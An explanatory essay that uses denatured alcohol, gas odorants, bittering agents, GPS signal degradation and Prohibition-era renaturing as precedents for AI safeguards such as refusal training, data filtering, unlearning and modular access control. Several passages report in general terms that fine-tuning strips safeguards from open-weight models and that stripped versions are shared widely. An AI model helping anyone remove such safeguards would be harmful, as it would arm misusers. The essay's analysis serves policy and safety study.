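# Denatured alcohol, gas odorants and bittering agents as precedents for building safety into AI models

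## How products and AI models are altered to prevent harm

Manufacturers and governments sometimes change a dangerous product before anyone buys it, to make it harder to misuse or to help people notice sooner when something goes wrong. Denatured alcohol is industrial alcohol with additives that make it unfit to drink. Gas companies add a strong-smelling odorant to fuel gas so that people can smell a leak. Makers of antifreeze and some household products add a bittering agent so that a child or a dog will spit the product out. AI developers have begun to attempt something comparable with AI models, the trained programs behind chatbots. They try to build a model that will not help any user with dangerous tasks such as making a biological weapon.

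These are dual-use goods, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, and the seller usually cannot tell which purpose a buyer has in mind. A merchant selling alcohol does not know whether the customer will clean machine parts with it or bottle it for drinking. Fuel gas is a partial exception because the danger is mostly accidental, but the gas company cannot know whose pipe will leak either. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives an AI example, a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher and someone who wants a virus to evade the immune system might both ask it in the same words. A system that has only those words to go on must guess, so it will refuse some legitimate users and help some malicious ones. Asking users to explain themselves helps little because they can lie.

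One answer is to find out more about the buyer. Wybitul proposes that AI companies require an identity check before a model answers certain kinds of question, or a biosafety certificate for the riskiest subjects, and estimates that a basic check costs under two dollars a person. American pharmacies already do a version of this with pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that people also use to make methamphetamine. A 2006 law lets shops sell it only from behind the counter and in limited amounts, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Legal Requirements for the Sale and Purchase of Drug Products Containing Pseudoephedrine*.

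Changing a product so that it matters less who buys it can partly replace restrictions on buyers. Under the US rules in the Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau's *Reclassification of Specially Denatured Spirits and Completely Denatured Alcohol Formulas* (2016), a business generally needs no permit to use alcohol with the additives that are most offensive and hardest to remove, but does need one for alcohol with milder additives.

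### Four kinds of alteration

The crudest alteration makes misuse unpleasant or poisonous. Denatured alcohol, for example, keeps all its ethanol but also contains additives that taste foul or are toxic.

An odorant makes a gas leak noticeable but leaves the gas just as flammable, so it would not hinder anyone who wanted to cause an explosion. It works because nearly everyone who smells gas wants to avoid one.

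A manufacturer can also leave out the dangerous part. Before Congress restricted pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that home drug laboratories wanted, Pfizer released Sudafed PE, a version of its cold medicine with a different decongestant. According to HeraldNet's *Sudafed takes aim at methamphetamine abuse*, the company also kept selling the original Sudafed.

A maker can also keep the sensitive part of a product separate and give it only to some users. Until May 2000, the United States deliberately degraded the signal that its Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites sent to the public. Authorised military receivers could recover the accurate signal with a secret key that changed daily, according to PocketGPSWorld's *GPS Selective Availability lifted 10 years ago*. Other receivers had an error of about 50 metres horizontally and up to 100 metres vertically.

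These alterations fail in different ways. A denaturant fails when someone removes it from the product. A tablet made without pseudoephedrine has none to extract, so a person who wants the drug has to get it elsewhere, which in Pfizer's case meant the company's older product. Switching to another product or source is called substitution, and because of it even a technically perfect alteration can achieve little.

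### Weights, pretraining, fine-tuning and refusal

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a numerical strength, called a weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with guidance from over 100 experts, describes how training sets these weights. When the model makes an error on an example, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Programmers do not write the model's knowledge down as rules, so a developer cannot remove its knowledge of virology, for example, by deleting a file. Wybitul notes that abilities are hard to define, hard to trace to particular pieces of training data and hard to remove without side effects.

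The first and largest round of training is pretraining. Developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, many of them text from the internet, over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model acquires its general knowledge at this stage, including dangerous knowledge. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

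Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images, for example. As in the original training, the procedure adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors, but the weights already encode a great deal, so fine-tuning needs far less data and computing power.

Refusal training is a form of fine-tuning in which the developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals. The developer hopes that the model will also decline similar requests it has never seen. Sometimes the model starts declining harmless requests too. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on controlling what models can do, distinguishes suppressing an ability from removing it, and classes refusal training as suppression. The model still has the knowledge but has been trained not to reveal it.

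A model with refusal training is rather like denatured alcohol in that it still contains what the misuser wants. The likeness ends there, since a refusal doesn't poison anyone. The other alterations also have rough counterparts. A developer can filter chosen material out of the pretraining data before the model learns from it, which is the Sudafed PE approach. Unlearning aims at a similar result by changing a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. The nearest thing to an odorant is probably a hidden mark in AI-generated text or images that lets other people recognise their origin. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a counterpart to the GPS arrangement, in which models have small extra modules that each learn mainly from one sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. Whoever runs the model can switch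 a module off for users who don't need it.

### Open-weight models and models on a company's servers

How much these alterations must withstand depends on who holds the model's weights. With many commercial models, the company keeps the weights and runs the model on its own servers, so users receive only the answers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and change the weights. Developers often call such models "open source", but this is usually wrong because they publish the weights without the training data and code. Some companies offer an intermediate arrangement, in which customers can fine-tune a model through the company's servers without receiving the weights.

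A company that keeps a model's weights private can do more than alter the model. It can use filters to block harmful requests and answers, watch for patterns of abuse, limit how fast a customer sends requests and close accounts. If someone finds a way round the safeguards, the company can repair the model for all its users at once.

Almost all of that protection disappears when a model's weights are public. The developer can publish a filter alongside the model, but users can choose not to run it. Refusal training is part of the weights, but users can fine-tune the model too, which can reverse that training. A team led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and could tamper with every one despite the built-in safeguards, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

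In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that developers cannot take back an open-weight model after release and have little power to enforce a licence that forbids harmful uses. A company can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can never close an open model, which is one reason to release a model in stages. The Chinese developer Z.AI had vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3 first, then offered access through its servers, and released the weights after the safety evaluations, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Z.AI wrote that paper with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

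People still have good reasons to want open weights. A hospital can run the model on its own machines and keep patient records on site, speakers of a neglected language can adapt it, and outside researchers can look for faults the developer missed or did not mention. Keeping the weights private also does not guarantee safety. Tse and colleagues note that customers have used companies' own fine-tuning services to override safeguards, and a thief who copied the weights would have everything a public release provides.

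Makers of ordinary goods keep control of some products after release and lose control of others. A drum of alcohol resembles an open-weight model because the seller has no control over it once it leaves the premises. GPS was more like a model on a company's servers, because the government ran the satellites. *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001) records that the government ended the degradation across the whole constellation at once. Existing receivers around the world improved without any modification.

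### Mistakes, casual misuse and determined misuse

An alteration may have to prevent harm by three kinds of people: someone who makes a mistake, such as a child who drinks antifreeze; a casual misuser, who would do harm if it were easy but has little skill and gives up quickly; and a determined misuser, who has skill, money and time.

AI has all three. A developer who fine-tunes an open-weight model on innocent data can accidentally weaken its safeguards without noticing. Among people who mean harm, Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups: ordinary users who rely on tricks and tools that others have published, skilled developers with a modest amount of computing power, professional teams able to retrain the whole model, and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's.

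Success at preventing accidents is poor evidence that a safeguard will stop determined misuse, mainly because people want to avoid accidents. Someone about to swallow antifreeze by mistake does not want to drink it, so a bad taste only has to warn them in time. A determined misuser wants to defeat the safeguard, and can study the finished product and make as many attempts as their resources allow. They need only one method that works, which may be one the designer never tested. Average success rates can also mislead, because if nearly all users are honest or careless, a safeguard can work for nearly all users and still fail against every determined misuser.

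A safeguard can therefore be useful even if it is easy to bypass. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that users can trivially disable the filters that accompany some open-weight models, but that the filters are useful against accidents and unsophisticated misusers. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues write that removing a model from a website that hosts models for download puts a significant barrier in front of many casual misusers, though a motivated person can still find a copy elsewhere.

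The casual misuser is the hardest of the three to place, because so much depends on whether skilled people share their work. Tse and colleagues argue that this sharing matters more than the abilities of any one group. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which an ordinary user then only has to download. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* counts thousands of such stripped versions already on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Someone who purifies a barrel of denatured alcohol, by contrast, gets only one barrel of drinkable alcohol and has to repeat the work for the next.

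The sharing problem can also affect physical systems, such as GPS. Engineers found that a fixed station at a known position could measure the error in the signal and broadcast a correction. The US Coast Guard ran a network of these stations, so a sailor could get around the degradation with a suitable receiver and no expertise.

### Questions for every case

The same questions apply to alcohol, gas, antifreeze and AI models, starting with how people chose the alteration. The Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau approves a denaturant only if it makes the spirits unfit to drink, protects the tax on drinkable alcohol and suits the industrial use. These requirements can conflict, since the worst-tasting additive might also ruin a perfume made with the spirits. The choice can also serve a purpose other than safety, such as protecting tax revenue, and then it would be odd to judge it on safety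 alone.

These measures also differ in who enforces them. A tax authority can inspect a distillery. Pfizer acted voluntarily, as did many other companies that the FDA says reformulated their cold medicines. A government or a hosting website might require safeguards on an open-weight model before its release, but afterward nobody can keep them in place on a private computer.

Altering a product to prevent harm always disadvantages legitimate users in some way, and the disadvantage may only become clear later. In *Proposed Administrative Order OTC000036*, which was open for comment until May 2025, the FDA proposed to remove oral phenylephrine, the decongestant in Sudafed PE, from the permitted nasal decongestants because it is "not effective". If the FDA is right, people with blocked noses who chose the altered product got a medicine that did not work. The disadvantage to civilian GPS users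 was easier to state. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, told them to expect positions up to ten times more accurate once the degradation stopped.

The method people use to undo an alteration matters less than how hard it is, whether they must repeat it each time, and what they end up with. A model that has lost its safeguards and half its competence is less useful to a misuser than one that works as well as before. The usual term for AI models is tamper resistance, meaning how much effort it takes to undo a model's safeguards by changing the model itself. The availability of substitutes also matters, because a misuser with an easy alternative doesn't need to undo anything.

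It is fairly easy to check that a drum contains the added chemical or that a model declines a list of test questions, but much harder to establish whether fewer people came to harm, especially when the harm is rare and the people who cause it hide. Bengio and colleagues say a key gap in the evidence is how well technical measures against misuse of open-weight models work in practice.

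## Denatured alcohol as a tax rule since 1855

Denatured alcohol began as a way to protect a tax. Most countries tax drinking alcohol heavily, but the ethanol (ethyl alcohol) in it is also one of the most useful chemicals in industry. Simmonds's *Alcohol, Its Production, Properties, Chemistry, And Industrial Applications*, a British reference work of 1919, lists its use as a fuel for heat and light, as a solvent for varnish resins, for extracting drugs, and in skin medicines. Simmonds doubted that any country wished to tax those uses, but varnish makers and gin distillers buy the same liquid.

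In 2016 the American tax on distilled spirits was $13.50 per proof gallon (a gallon that is half alcohol), according to the Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau. At that rate the tax on 100 gallons of 95 per cent alcohol is $2,565, but a manufacturer who uses denatured alcohol pays none of it.

### How Britain chose wood naphtha

In the early 1850s British manufacturers paid the same duty on alcohol as drinkers did. Simmonds writes that some made do with inferior substitutes and others struggled against competitors on the Continent, where the duty was small. French manufacturers could use pure alcohol duty free. In 1853 an inventor who had patented a lubricant to replace sperm whale oil asked the Treasury for untaxed alcohol to make it. George Phillips, who ran the Inland Revenue's laboratory, then ran a long series of experiments to find out whether manufacturers in general could have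 untaxed alcohol without endangering the tax revenue from drink.

Phillips proposed adding crude wood naphtha, a foul liquid made by heating wood in closed vessels and consisting mostly of methanol. The government put his proposal to three chemists, Thomas Graham, August Wilhelm Hofmann and Theophilus Redwood. They favoured a mixture with 10 per cent wood naphtha, which they thought industry could use duty free "without serious detriment to the revenue", in Simmonds's summary. This modest standard allowed for some lost revenue. Parliament legalised the mixture in 1855 under the name "methylated spirits". A year later, HMSO's *Reports on the successful application of methylated spirit* reprinted the chemists' report alongside accounts from manufacturers and scientists who had used the new spirit.

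Wood naphtha suited industry because methyl alcohol behaves so much like ethyl alcohol. According to Simmonds, the two work equally well for the great majority of industrial purposes, so a varnish maker lost little by using a mixture. The other substances in the naphtha gave it much of its character but were present in tiny amounts. In the later industrial grade, which had half as much naphtha, everything apart from alcohols and water came to about 0.6 per cent. These substances were also hard to remove because there were so many of them. *Ethanol Denaturants*, an older list of European formulas, describes British wood naphtha as a complex but stable "cocktail" that nobody can easily take out of the spirit.

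The 1855 Act also reduced illegal sales to manufacturers, a benefit that had little to do with the chemistry. Illegal distillers had been selling much of their output to varnish makers and other manufacturers who wanted to avoid the duty. Simmonds says this market practically vanished once those customers could buy untaxed alcohol legally, though he gives no figures from before and after. Illegal distilling for drinkers continued. In 1914 the authorities recorded 1,016 detections and seizures of illicit distilling equipment and materials in Ireland, and two in Scotland.

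### What makes a good denaturant

The US Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau's *What Makes a Good Denaturant?* lists the requirements for an additive. It should make the spirits undrinkable, suit their use, have a warning taste or smell, be difficult to separate from the alcohol, and be "universally acceptable".

The warning mainly helps people who pick up the wrong bottle. The denaturant also needs to be hard to separate from the alcohol, because some people know what is in the bottle and want to sell it as vodka. Ordinary distillation works because the vapour from a boiling mixture contains more of one ingredient than the liquid does. Some pairs of liquids form an azeotrope, a mixture whose vapour has the same composition as the liquid, so simple distillation cannot separate them any further. The bureau gives forming an azeotrope as an example of what it looks for.

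Tax officials also need to recognise denatured alcohol. From June 1918 British producers coloured the retail grade with methyl violet, a purple dye, so anyone could see what it was. A laboratory can detect less obvious additives, and the American bureau tests samples against the legal formula, allowing 5 per cent either way.

The additive must also be cheap, because the tax exemption is meant to give industry cheap alcohol and an expensive additive would cancel part of the saving. It must also be harmless to the finished product, and this requirement causes most of the problems. In Britain's retail grade, a small dose of mineral naphtha, a petroleum product, made the spirit nastier but also turned it cloudy when anyone added water, which Simmonds notes was a "marked drawback" for users who needed it diluted.

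No single additive meets every requirement for every trade, so Britain and the United States both ended up with a heavily denatured alcohol for the public and less heavily denatured versions for particular industries.

### How Britain came to have several grades

Until 1861 only manufacturers could use methylated spirit. The UK Parliament then let the public use it for any purpose except drink and medicine. Under the *Revenue (No. 2) Act 1861*, a retailer could sell a customer no more than one gallon at a time and keep no more than 50 gallons in stock.

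Some customers drank the denatured spirit that shops sold. In April 1891 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, George Goschen, told the House of Commons how the Inland Revenue planned to respond, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. It would make the spirit "more nauseous" and require shopkeepers it suspected of supplying drinkers to record each sale with the buyer's name and address. It would seek a £100 fine against any shopkeeper who ignored a warning and kept selling to a known drinker.

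The public then got "mineralised" methylated spirit, the old mixture with 0.375 per cent mineral naphtha added, while the ordinary kind went only to manufacturers. In 1906, on the advice of a government committee, the authorities halved the wood naphtha in the manufacturers' grade to 5 per cent, which made it cheaper and purer.

To buy the milder spirit, a manufacturer had to apply to the local Surveyor of Customs and Excise, who reported on the application. A firm that wanted more than 50 gallons a year usually had to give a bond, a financial guarantee that it would use the spirit properly. The manufacturer then received a book of official requisitions, which it needed to buy from any supplier, and inspectors visited occasionally. None of this applied to households buying the nastier kind. Simmonds thought the system for manufacturers "not unduly irksome" and reported that they found it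 easy to work with.

Even 5 per cent wood naphtha was too much for a few trades. Section 8 of the UK Parliament's *Finance Act, 1902* let officials authorise other duty-free alcohol for a manufacturer who could prove that methylated spirit was "unsuitable or detrimental". These firms usually received plain alcohol under bond and denatured it on their own premises with something that suited the work. Makers of aniline dyes, for example, could use aniline, which they would have added anyway. Makers of fulminates, the explosives in detonators, used bone oil only because it made the alcohol undrinkable. Officials could permit pure alcohol as a last resort.

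The aniline case is about as good as denaturing gets, because the additive has no drawback for the user. An AI developer might aim for something similar by removing knowledge that a particular kind of customer doesn't need, such as most virology from a model that handles insurance claims. This is harder for a model meant to serve everyone, just as it was hard to find one denaturant for every trade.

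### The American law of 1906

The United States followed Britain half a century later, when Congress passed *An Act For the withdrawal from bond, tax free, of domestic alcohol* in June 1906. The act took effect on 1 January 1907 and covered alcohol for industry and for fuel, light and power. Its supporters hoped it would create a new farm product. Wright (1907), in *A Practical Handbook on the Distillation of Alcohol from Farm Products*, presented denatured alcohol to farmers as a substitute for petrol and a new way to make money from grain and potatoes.

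The first standard formula resembled the British one. The distiller added 10 gallons of methyl alcohol and half a gallon of benzine, a light petroleum liquid, to every 100 gallons of alcohol. The law classed the result as completely denatured alcohol. Simmonds records a later alternative with only two gallons of wood spirit and half a gallon of pyridine bases, which smell terrible.

The regulations Wright reprints show how little the tax authorities trusted distillers, shops and users. A distiller had to build a separate denaturing warehouse with no door or window into the distillery and a secure room inside for the additives. A government officer held the keys, sent a pint of each tank of additive for analysis and supervised the mixing. The finished alcohol left in light green barrels, and shops had to label it in red on white. Nobody was allowed to add anything to it or take anything out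 before using it, and even diluting it with water counted as tampering.

The regulations acknowledged that complete denaturing made alcohol useless to many industries, so officials would approve special denaturants "when absolutely necessary" and subject the less heavily denatured alcohol to the "strictest surveillance". Manufacturers proposed formulas to the Commissioner of Internal Revenue, who normally allowed one for each class of industry. The early formulas used substances that each trade could tolerate: camphor and methyl alcohol for celluloid makers, a nicotine solution with dyes for tobacco companies, and methyl alcohol, castor oil and lye for makers of transparent soap.

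### Why milder alcohol needs more supervision

The American bureau watches specially denatured alcohol more closely than completely denatured alcohol because people are more likely to drink it or turn it back into drinkable alcohol, and the government would lose tax either way. Regulators have to judge how much to rely on the chemical and how much on the permit, and the American rules have changed over time. In 1907 a manufacturer who used 50 gallons or more of completely denatured alcohol a month needed a permit and had to keep the alcohol in a locked room. Today such a manufacturer doesn't need a permit and has to keep records only if the bureau asks for them.

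An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can likewise offer a heavily restricted version to everyone and a more capable one to customers it has checked. The developer of an open-weight model can't use permits to limit who gets it, so the protection has to come from the alteration to the model itself.

### Present rules in the United States, Britain and the European Union

*Completely Denatured Alcohol Formulas*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives the five current American formulas for complete denaturing. None of them lists methyl alcohol, the main additive in 1907.

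| Formula | Added to every 100 gallons of alcohol | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| No. 18 | 2.5 gallons of methyl isobutyl ketone or a similar solvent, 0.5 gallon of acetaldol, 0.125 gallon of pyronate, 1 gallon of kerosene, petrol or similar | General |
| No. 19 | 4 gallons of methyl isobutyl ketone or a similar solvent, 1 gallon of kerosene, petrol or similar | General |
| No. 20 | 2 gallons of petrol, kerosene or similar, or 5 gallons of toluene | Fuel only |
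| No. 35 | About 30 gallons of ethyl acetate | General |
| No. 12-A | 5 gallons of toluene or heptane | General |

The last two were specially denatured formulas until 2016, when the bureau concluded that their additives are very difficult to separate from the alcohol and reclassified them as completely denatured. The recipe for No. 35 stayed the same, but its users no longer needed permits. The bureau also removed benzene from No. 12-A because the Environmental Protection Agency lists it as a hazardous air pollutant.

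Specially denatured alcohol, by contrast, requires a permit. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Distribution and Use of Denatured Alcohol and Rum*, a business that wants to use or deal in it must apply for one and estimate how much it will need in a year. Users must keep records and send in an annual report. They may use each formula only for the purposes on its official list. Formula 45, for instance, which has 300 pounds of shellac in every 100 gallons, is authorised only for candy glaze. The bureau must also approve the recipe and process for every product they make with specially denatured alcohol.

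Officers may enter the premises during business hours, inspect the records and take samples. They may hold a suspicious container for up to 72 hours without going to court. Anyone who breaks the rules owes the full spirits tax on the alcohol concerned, whether it was specially or completely denatured.

Under these rules, officials decide whether a product is fit to drink solely from its composition, ignoring its price, label and advertising. Videojet, a maker of industrial printing equipment, objected in 2013 that a label tells people what a product is for and whether it is poisonous. The bureau answered that people could then evade the tax by labelling spirits as not for drinking and selling them to drinkers. The bureau's reasoning also applies to an open-weight model whose licence forbids harmful use but which will do whatever the user asks.

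Britain replaced the methylated spirits system on 1 July 2005, though the classes changed "largely in name only", according to HMRC's *The Denatured Alcohol System*, an internal manual of the British tax authority. Mineralised methylated spirits became completely denatured alcohol, and industrial methylated spirits became industrial denatured alcohol. A third class, trade specific denatured alcohol, covers formulas for particular trades. The public can buy completely denatured alcohol without authorisation. A business needs HMRC's approval to buy the other two, and the supplier has to check that approval. Atom Scientific, a British laboratory supplier, requires customers to send their HMRC licence before it accepts an order, according to its catalogue page *Industrial Methylated Spirits 90% (GW)*. The licence also limits the amount and bottle size they can buy, even though the bottles on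 offer start at half a litre.

The European Union has to make one country's denatured alcohol acceptable to another's tax authorities. A 1992 directive exempts completely denatured alcohol from duty across the Union if it follows a formula that one member state has notified and the others have accepted. For years each country had its own formula, but most now use a common one. It adds one litre of isopropyl alcohol, one litre of methyl ethyl ketone and one gram of denatonium benzoate, an extremely bitter compound, to every 100 litres of pure alcohol. Additives make up about 2 per cent of the mixture, compared with 10 per cent in 1855. The directive also exempts less heavily denatured alcohol used in products not meant for human consumption, such as perfume, and national authorities supervise the firms that use it.

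### What denaturing costs legitimate users

The additives are usually the smaller part of the cost. When Simmonds was writing, Britain paid producers a rebate of three pence per proof gallon to make up for the expense of excise supervision. In the United States, the bureau received 1,163 applications in the 2015 fiscal year to approve products made with specially denatured alcohol. An official had to read each application, and all of them came from businesses with a lawful use for the alcohol.

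The 2016 revision was mainly meant to reduce that paperwork. The bureau created a general recipe covering 15 kinds of specially denatured alcohol. A permit holder can now use any of them without individual approval if the product contains enough other ingredients to make the alcohol undrinkable and impossible to reclaim. The bureau had also proposed to delete 16 formulas that nobody seemed to be using.

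A formula can also be unusable for reasons that officials did not foresee. The 1906 rules required alcohol to be at least 180 proof, or 90 per cent, before denaturing. This suited most industries, but some tobacco companies used a cruder spirit whose fruity odours gave their brands part of their character. Redistilling the spirit to 180 proof removed the odours, according to a letter in Boston Apothecary's *Harris Eastman Sawyer, Frederick Felton and the Free Alcohol Law*. Congress amended the law in March 1907 to let distillers denature rum of 150 proof. Over a century later, Videojet made a similar complaint about the bureau's recipe for ink solvents, which required one of three specific additives. The company said it generally could not add them because a solvent has to match its ink. The bureau kept the requirement, noting that other firms were able to comply.

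The farmers Wright was addressing did worst. A few years after the law passed, the Senate Finance Committee's *Manufacture of denatured alcohol by mixing domestic and wood alcohol* found that cheap, tax-free denatured alcohol had not reached them. The tax had been only one obstacle. The 1907 amendment had removed some of the more onerous regulations, but a distilling plant was still expensive, and making alcohol good enough to denature took considerable skill.

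Users also depend on the supply of the additive. In June 1918, when the war had made wood naphtha scarce in Britain, the authorities cut it to 2 or 3 per cent in the industrial grades and 5 per cent in the retail grade. They restored the old recipes the following January, except that they kept the purple dye.

### Fraud

Renaturing, or removing the denaturants so that people can drink the alcohol, is an old trade. In nineteenth-century England, some businesses removed the taste of wood naphtha from methylated spirit until the law stopped them. Section 133 of the UK Parliament's *Spirits Act, 1880* treated any liquid containing methyl alcohol as untaxed spirit, liable to duty, if someone had purified it enough to remove even part of its flavour or smell. Purifying it without paying the duty was therefore a tax offence, and anyone who paid had little reason to purify the spirit.

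Nobody has a good measure of how much tax governments lose this way. Renatured alcohol that passes for vodka does not appear in the statistics, and the number of seizures depends on how hard officials look. Their worries are clearer from the rules. For example, the American bureau lets a manufacturer send a customer only one free sample of an unapproved product, because a series of samples could become a way of distributing it. In the United States in the 1920s, when legal liquor was unavailable, diversion became a large, organized business.

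### People who drink it anyway

People can drink denatured alcohol without removing the denaturant. The nastier spirit that Goschen promised in 1891 evidently did not deter everyone. In February 1919 an MP asked about women drinking methylated spirits, and the Home Secretary, Edward Shortt, replied that it was "not a new evil". He doubted there was any way to protect people addicted to it (Hansard, 1919).

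Four years later, a minister told the Commons that officials had found no practicable way to make methylated spirits more unpalatable (Hansard, 1923). One MP complained that a single constable had brought four drinkers before a London court in four days. Another asked whether a lower tax on ordinary spirits would reduce the drinking of methylated spirits. This was a fair question, because the tax that made denaturing necessary had also left methylated spirits as the cheapest way to get drunk.

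Few people in interwar England drank denatured alcohol, and most of those who did lived in poor urban districts. That fits the idea that a foul taste deters nearly everyone who has an alternative. It is much less of a deterrent to someone who is dependent on alcohol and cannot afford anything else, and a more poisonous denaturant does that person more harm without necessarily reducing how much they drink.

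Such drinkers also depend on the producer to use the alcohol listed on the label. In December 2016 more than 70 people died in the Siberian city of Irkutsk after drinking a hawthorn-scented bath lotion. People there had long bought it as cheap alcohol, and the label listed ethanol, but this batch contained methanol.

The coronavirus pandemic showed that denaturing had a safety purpose separate from the tax. In March 2020 American shops ran out of hand sanitizer, which is mostly alcohol, and hundreds of liquor distilleries offered to make it. The tax bureau waived several of its permit rules, and Congress exempted the alcohol from tax for the rest of the year, provided that producers followed the FDA's guidance. The exemption removed the original reason for denaturing, but the FDA still required it because young children swallow hand sanitizer, and a bitter taste makes them less likely to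 take a second mouthful. Distillers' trade groups objected that the additives hindered production during a shortage, but the agency kept the requirement.

That summer the FDA began finding methanol, which it did not permit even as a denaturant, in imported hand sanitizers. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention identified 15 adults in Arizona and New Mexico who were hospitalized with methanol poisoning in May and June 2020 after swallowing hand sanitizer. Four died, and three others left hospital with damaged sight. Because the products broke the rules, these cases provide little evidence of how well a lawful denaturant deters drinkers. They do confirm that some adults will drink products not meant for drinking, and that the harm depends on which chemicals the products contain.

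## Poisoned industrial alcohol during US Prohibition

National Prohibition began in the United States in January 1920, when the Eighteenth Amendment banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drink. Industry still needed alcohol, so the National Prohibition Act was meant, as its title stated, both to prohibit intoxicating beverages and to ensure an ample supply of alcohol for lawful businesses. Congress relied on denaturing to serve both purposes and kept the two tiers that grew out of the 1906 Act. Anyone could buy completely denatured alcohol, but a business needed a permit for the milder, specially denatured kind.

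Officials had designed this system to protect a tax. Before 1920, a criminal who renatured industrial alcohol competed with legal whiskey and gained only the unpaid tax. Under Prohibition, the criminal faced very little legal competition and could keep most of the price of a bottle.

The main official account of how well denaturing worked is the National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement's *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931). President Hoover appointed the commission in 1929, and it is usually called the Wickersham Commission, after its chairman.

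### Why better chemistry was not enough

The commission concluded that making denatured alcohol impossible to renature was "not wholly feasible". A skilled chemist with the right equipment could recover drinkable alcohol from almost any mixture, and bootleggers could afford the chemist and the equipment. They had the most reason to pay for them when agents were restricting other sources of liquor, so success against smugglers could lead to more renaturing.

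The law treated completely denatured alcohol as safe, so the National Prohibition Act no longer applied once a plant had added the chemicals. Lincoln Andrews, the Treasury official in charge of enforcement, testified about this alcohol in April 1926 at Senate Judiciary Committee hearings, published as *The National Prohibition Law* (1926). Until about two months earlier, he said, "we all believed" that nobody could renature the alcohol in antifreeze and that shops could sell it as freely as water. Then his agents found a plant making drinkable alcohol from antifreeze, and another in the same city using embalming fluid.

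Andrews attributed this to rapid progress in chemistry. The earlier confidence may also have rested partly on a lack of attempts, because bootleggers had an easier source at first. By his account, they began by taking real whiskey from warehouses with the help of corrupt officials. Similarly, if nobody has removed a new safeguard from an AI model, the reason may be that an older model without it still does what misusers want.

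Most diversion involved specially denatured alcohol, whose additives were easier to remove. The commission saw no way to abolish this type of alcohol without ending many kinds of lawful business. TIME reported in 1930 that American industry had used more than 84 million gallons of denatured alcohol the year before. Over nine million gallons had gone into vinegar, and vinegar makers could hardly use alcohol containing petrol or wood alcohol.

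### Front companies and independent denaturing plants

According to Andrews, the most popular way for bootleggers to get industrial alcohol was to set up a company in a trade that used it, obtain a permit and withdraw much more than the company needed. Some permit holders only pretended to make tobacco spray, the best-known cover product, and others claimed to make perfume or toiletries. These companies had to sell some of their official product to justify their existence, and they sold it cheaply because their profits came from bootlegging. Honest manufacturers then had to compete with them on price.

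Before Prohibition, distillers denatured alcohol on their own premises. Once it began, about 30 separate plants obtained permits to buy pure alcohol from distilleries, denature it and sell it on. Andrews could see no economic reason for them and called them "nothing more or less than bootlegging organizations". When his men began to supervise the plants in the Philadelphia district closely, output there fell from 1.7 million gallons in January 1926 to 500,000 in February. *Prohibition Still at Its Worst* (Fisher, 1928) quotes Chester Mills, who ran enforcement in New York, on a similar collapse there. Sixteen independent plants in and around the city produced 11 million gallons in 1925, and by 1927 Mills had cut that to less than 500,000 a year. A better formula would have done little about such plants, because they could leave the denaturant out.

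The government could not close every business it suspected. Andrews had refused to renew 340 permits in New York, but learned the evening before he testified that a federal appeals court had ruled against annual reviews. He could still revoke a permit for cause, but that required evidence that would stand up in court, and he complained that the biggest bootleggers kept the cleanest books.

Senator James Reed of Missouri objected to giving officials more discretion. He said a company might invest millions of dollars in a factory, and an official could then ruin the company by refusing to renew its permit. He also doubted that the officials deserved such trust. By February 1926 the Prohibition Unit had lost 875 employees through dismissal or resignation for cause, 123 of them over extortion, bribery or soliciting money. Andrews agreed that it would be unsafe to give such a body power over businesses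 without a full trial in court.

Even when run honestly, the permit system did not control what happened to alcohol after the permit holder sold it. *Separate Report of Monte M. Lemann*, a statement by one of the Wickersham commissioners, describes the "cover house", a business that bought products made with specially denatured alcohol from permit holders and resold them to illegal plants. The government was unsure whether it had any right to inspect a cover house's records. The Wickersham Commission thought that tracing alcohol beyond the permit holder's sale would require more intrusion than American businessmen were used to. An AI company that offers a less restricted model only to customers it has checked would have similar trouble if one of them resold access.

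### The formula of January 1927

At the start of 1927 the Treasury introduced a more poisonous formula. For every 100 parts of alcohol, manufacturers now had to add 4 parts of methanol (wood alcohol), 2.25 parts of foul-smelling pyridine bases and 0.5 parts of benzene (Rothman, 2015, *The History of Poisoned Alcohol Includes an Unlikely Culprit*). TIME warned in January 1927 that three ordinary drinks of the mixture could cause blindness.

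Newspapers called this a doubling of the poison. The new dose of methanol, four gallons per hundred, was twice that in one of the older recipes but less than half the ten gallons in the original recipe of 1907. American denatured alcohol had therefore been poisonous long before Prohibition, but in the 1920s large numbers of people were drinking it, usually without knowing. Blum, in *How the Government Poisoned People During Prohibition*, lists mercury salts, formaldehyde, chloroform and carbolic acid among the other additives in use by mid-1927, and says that some alcohol contained up to 10 per cent methanol.

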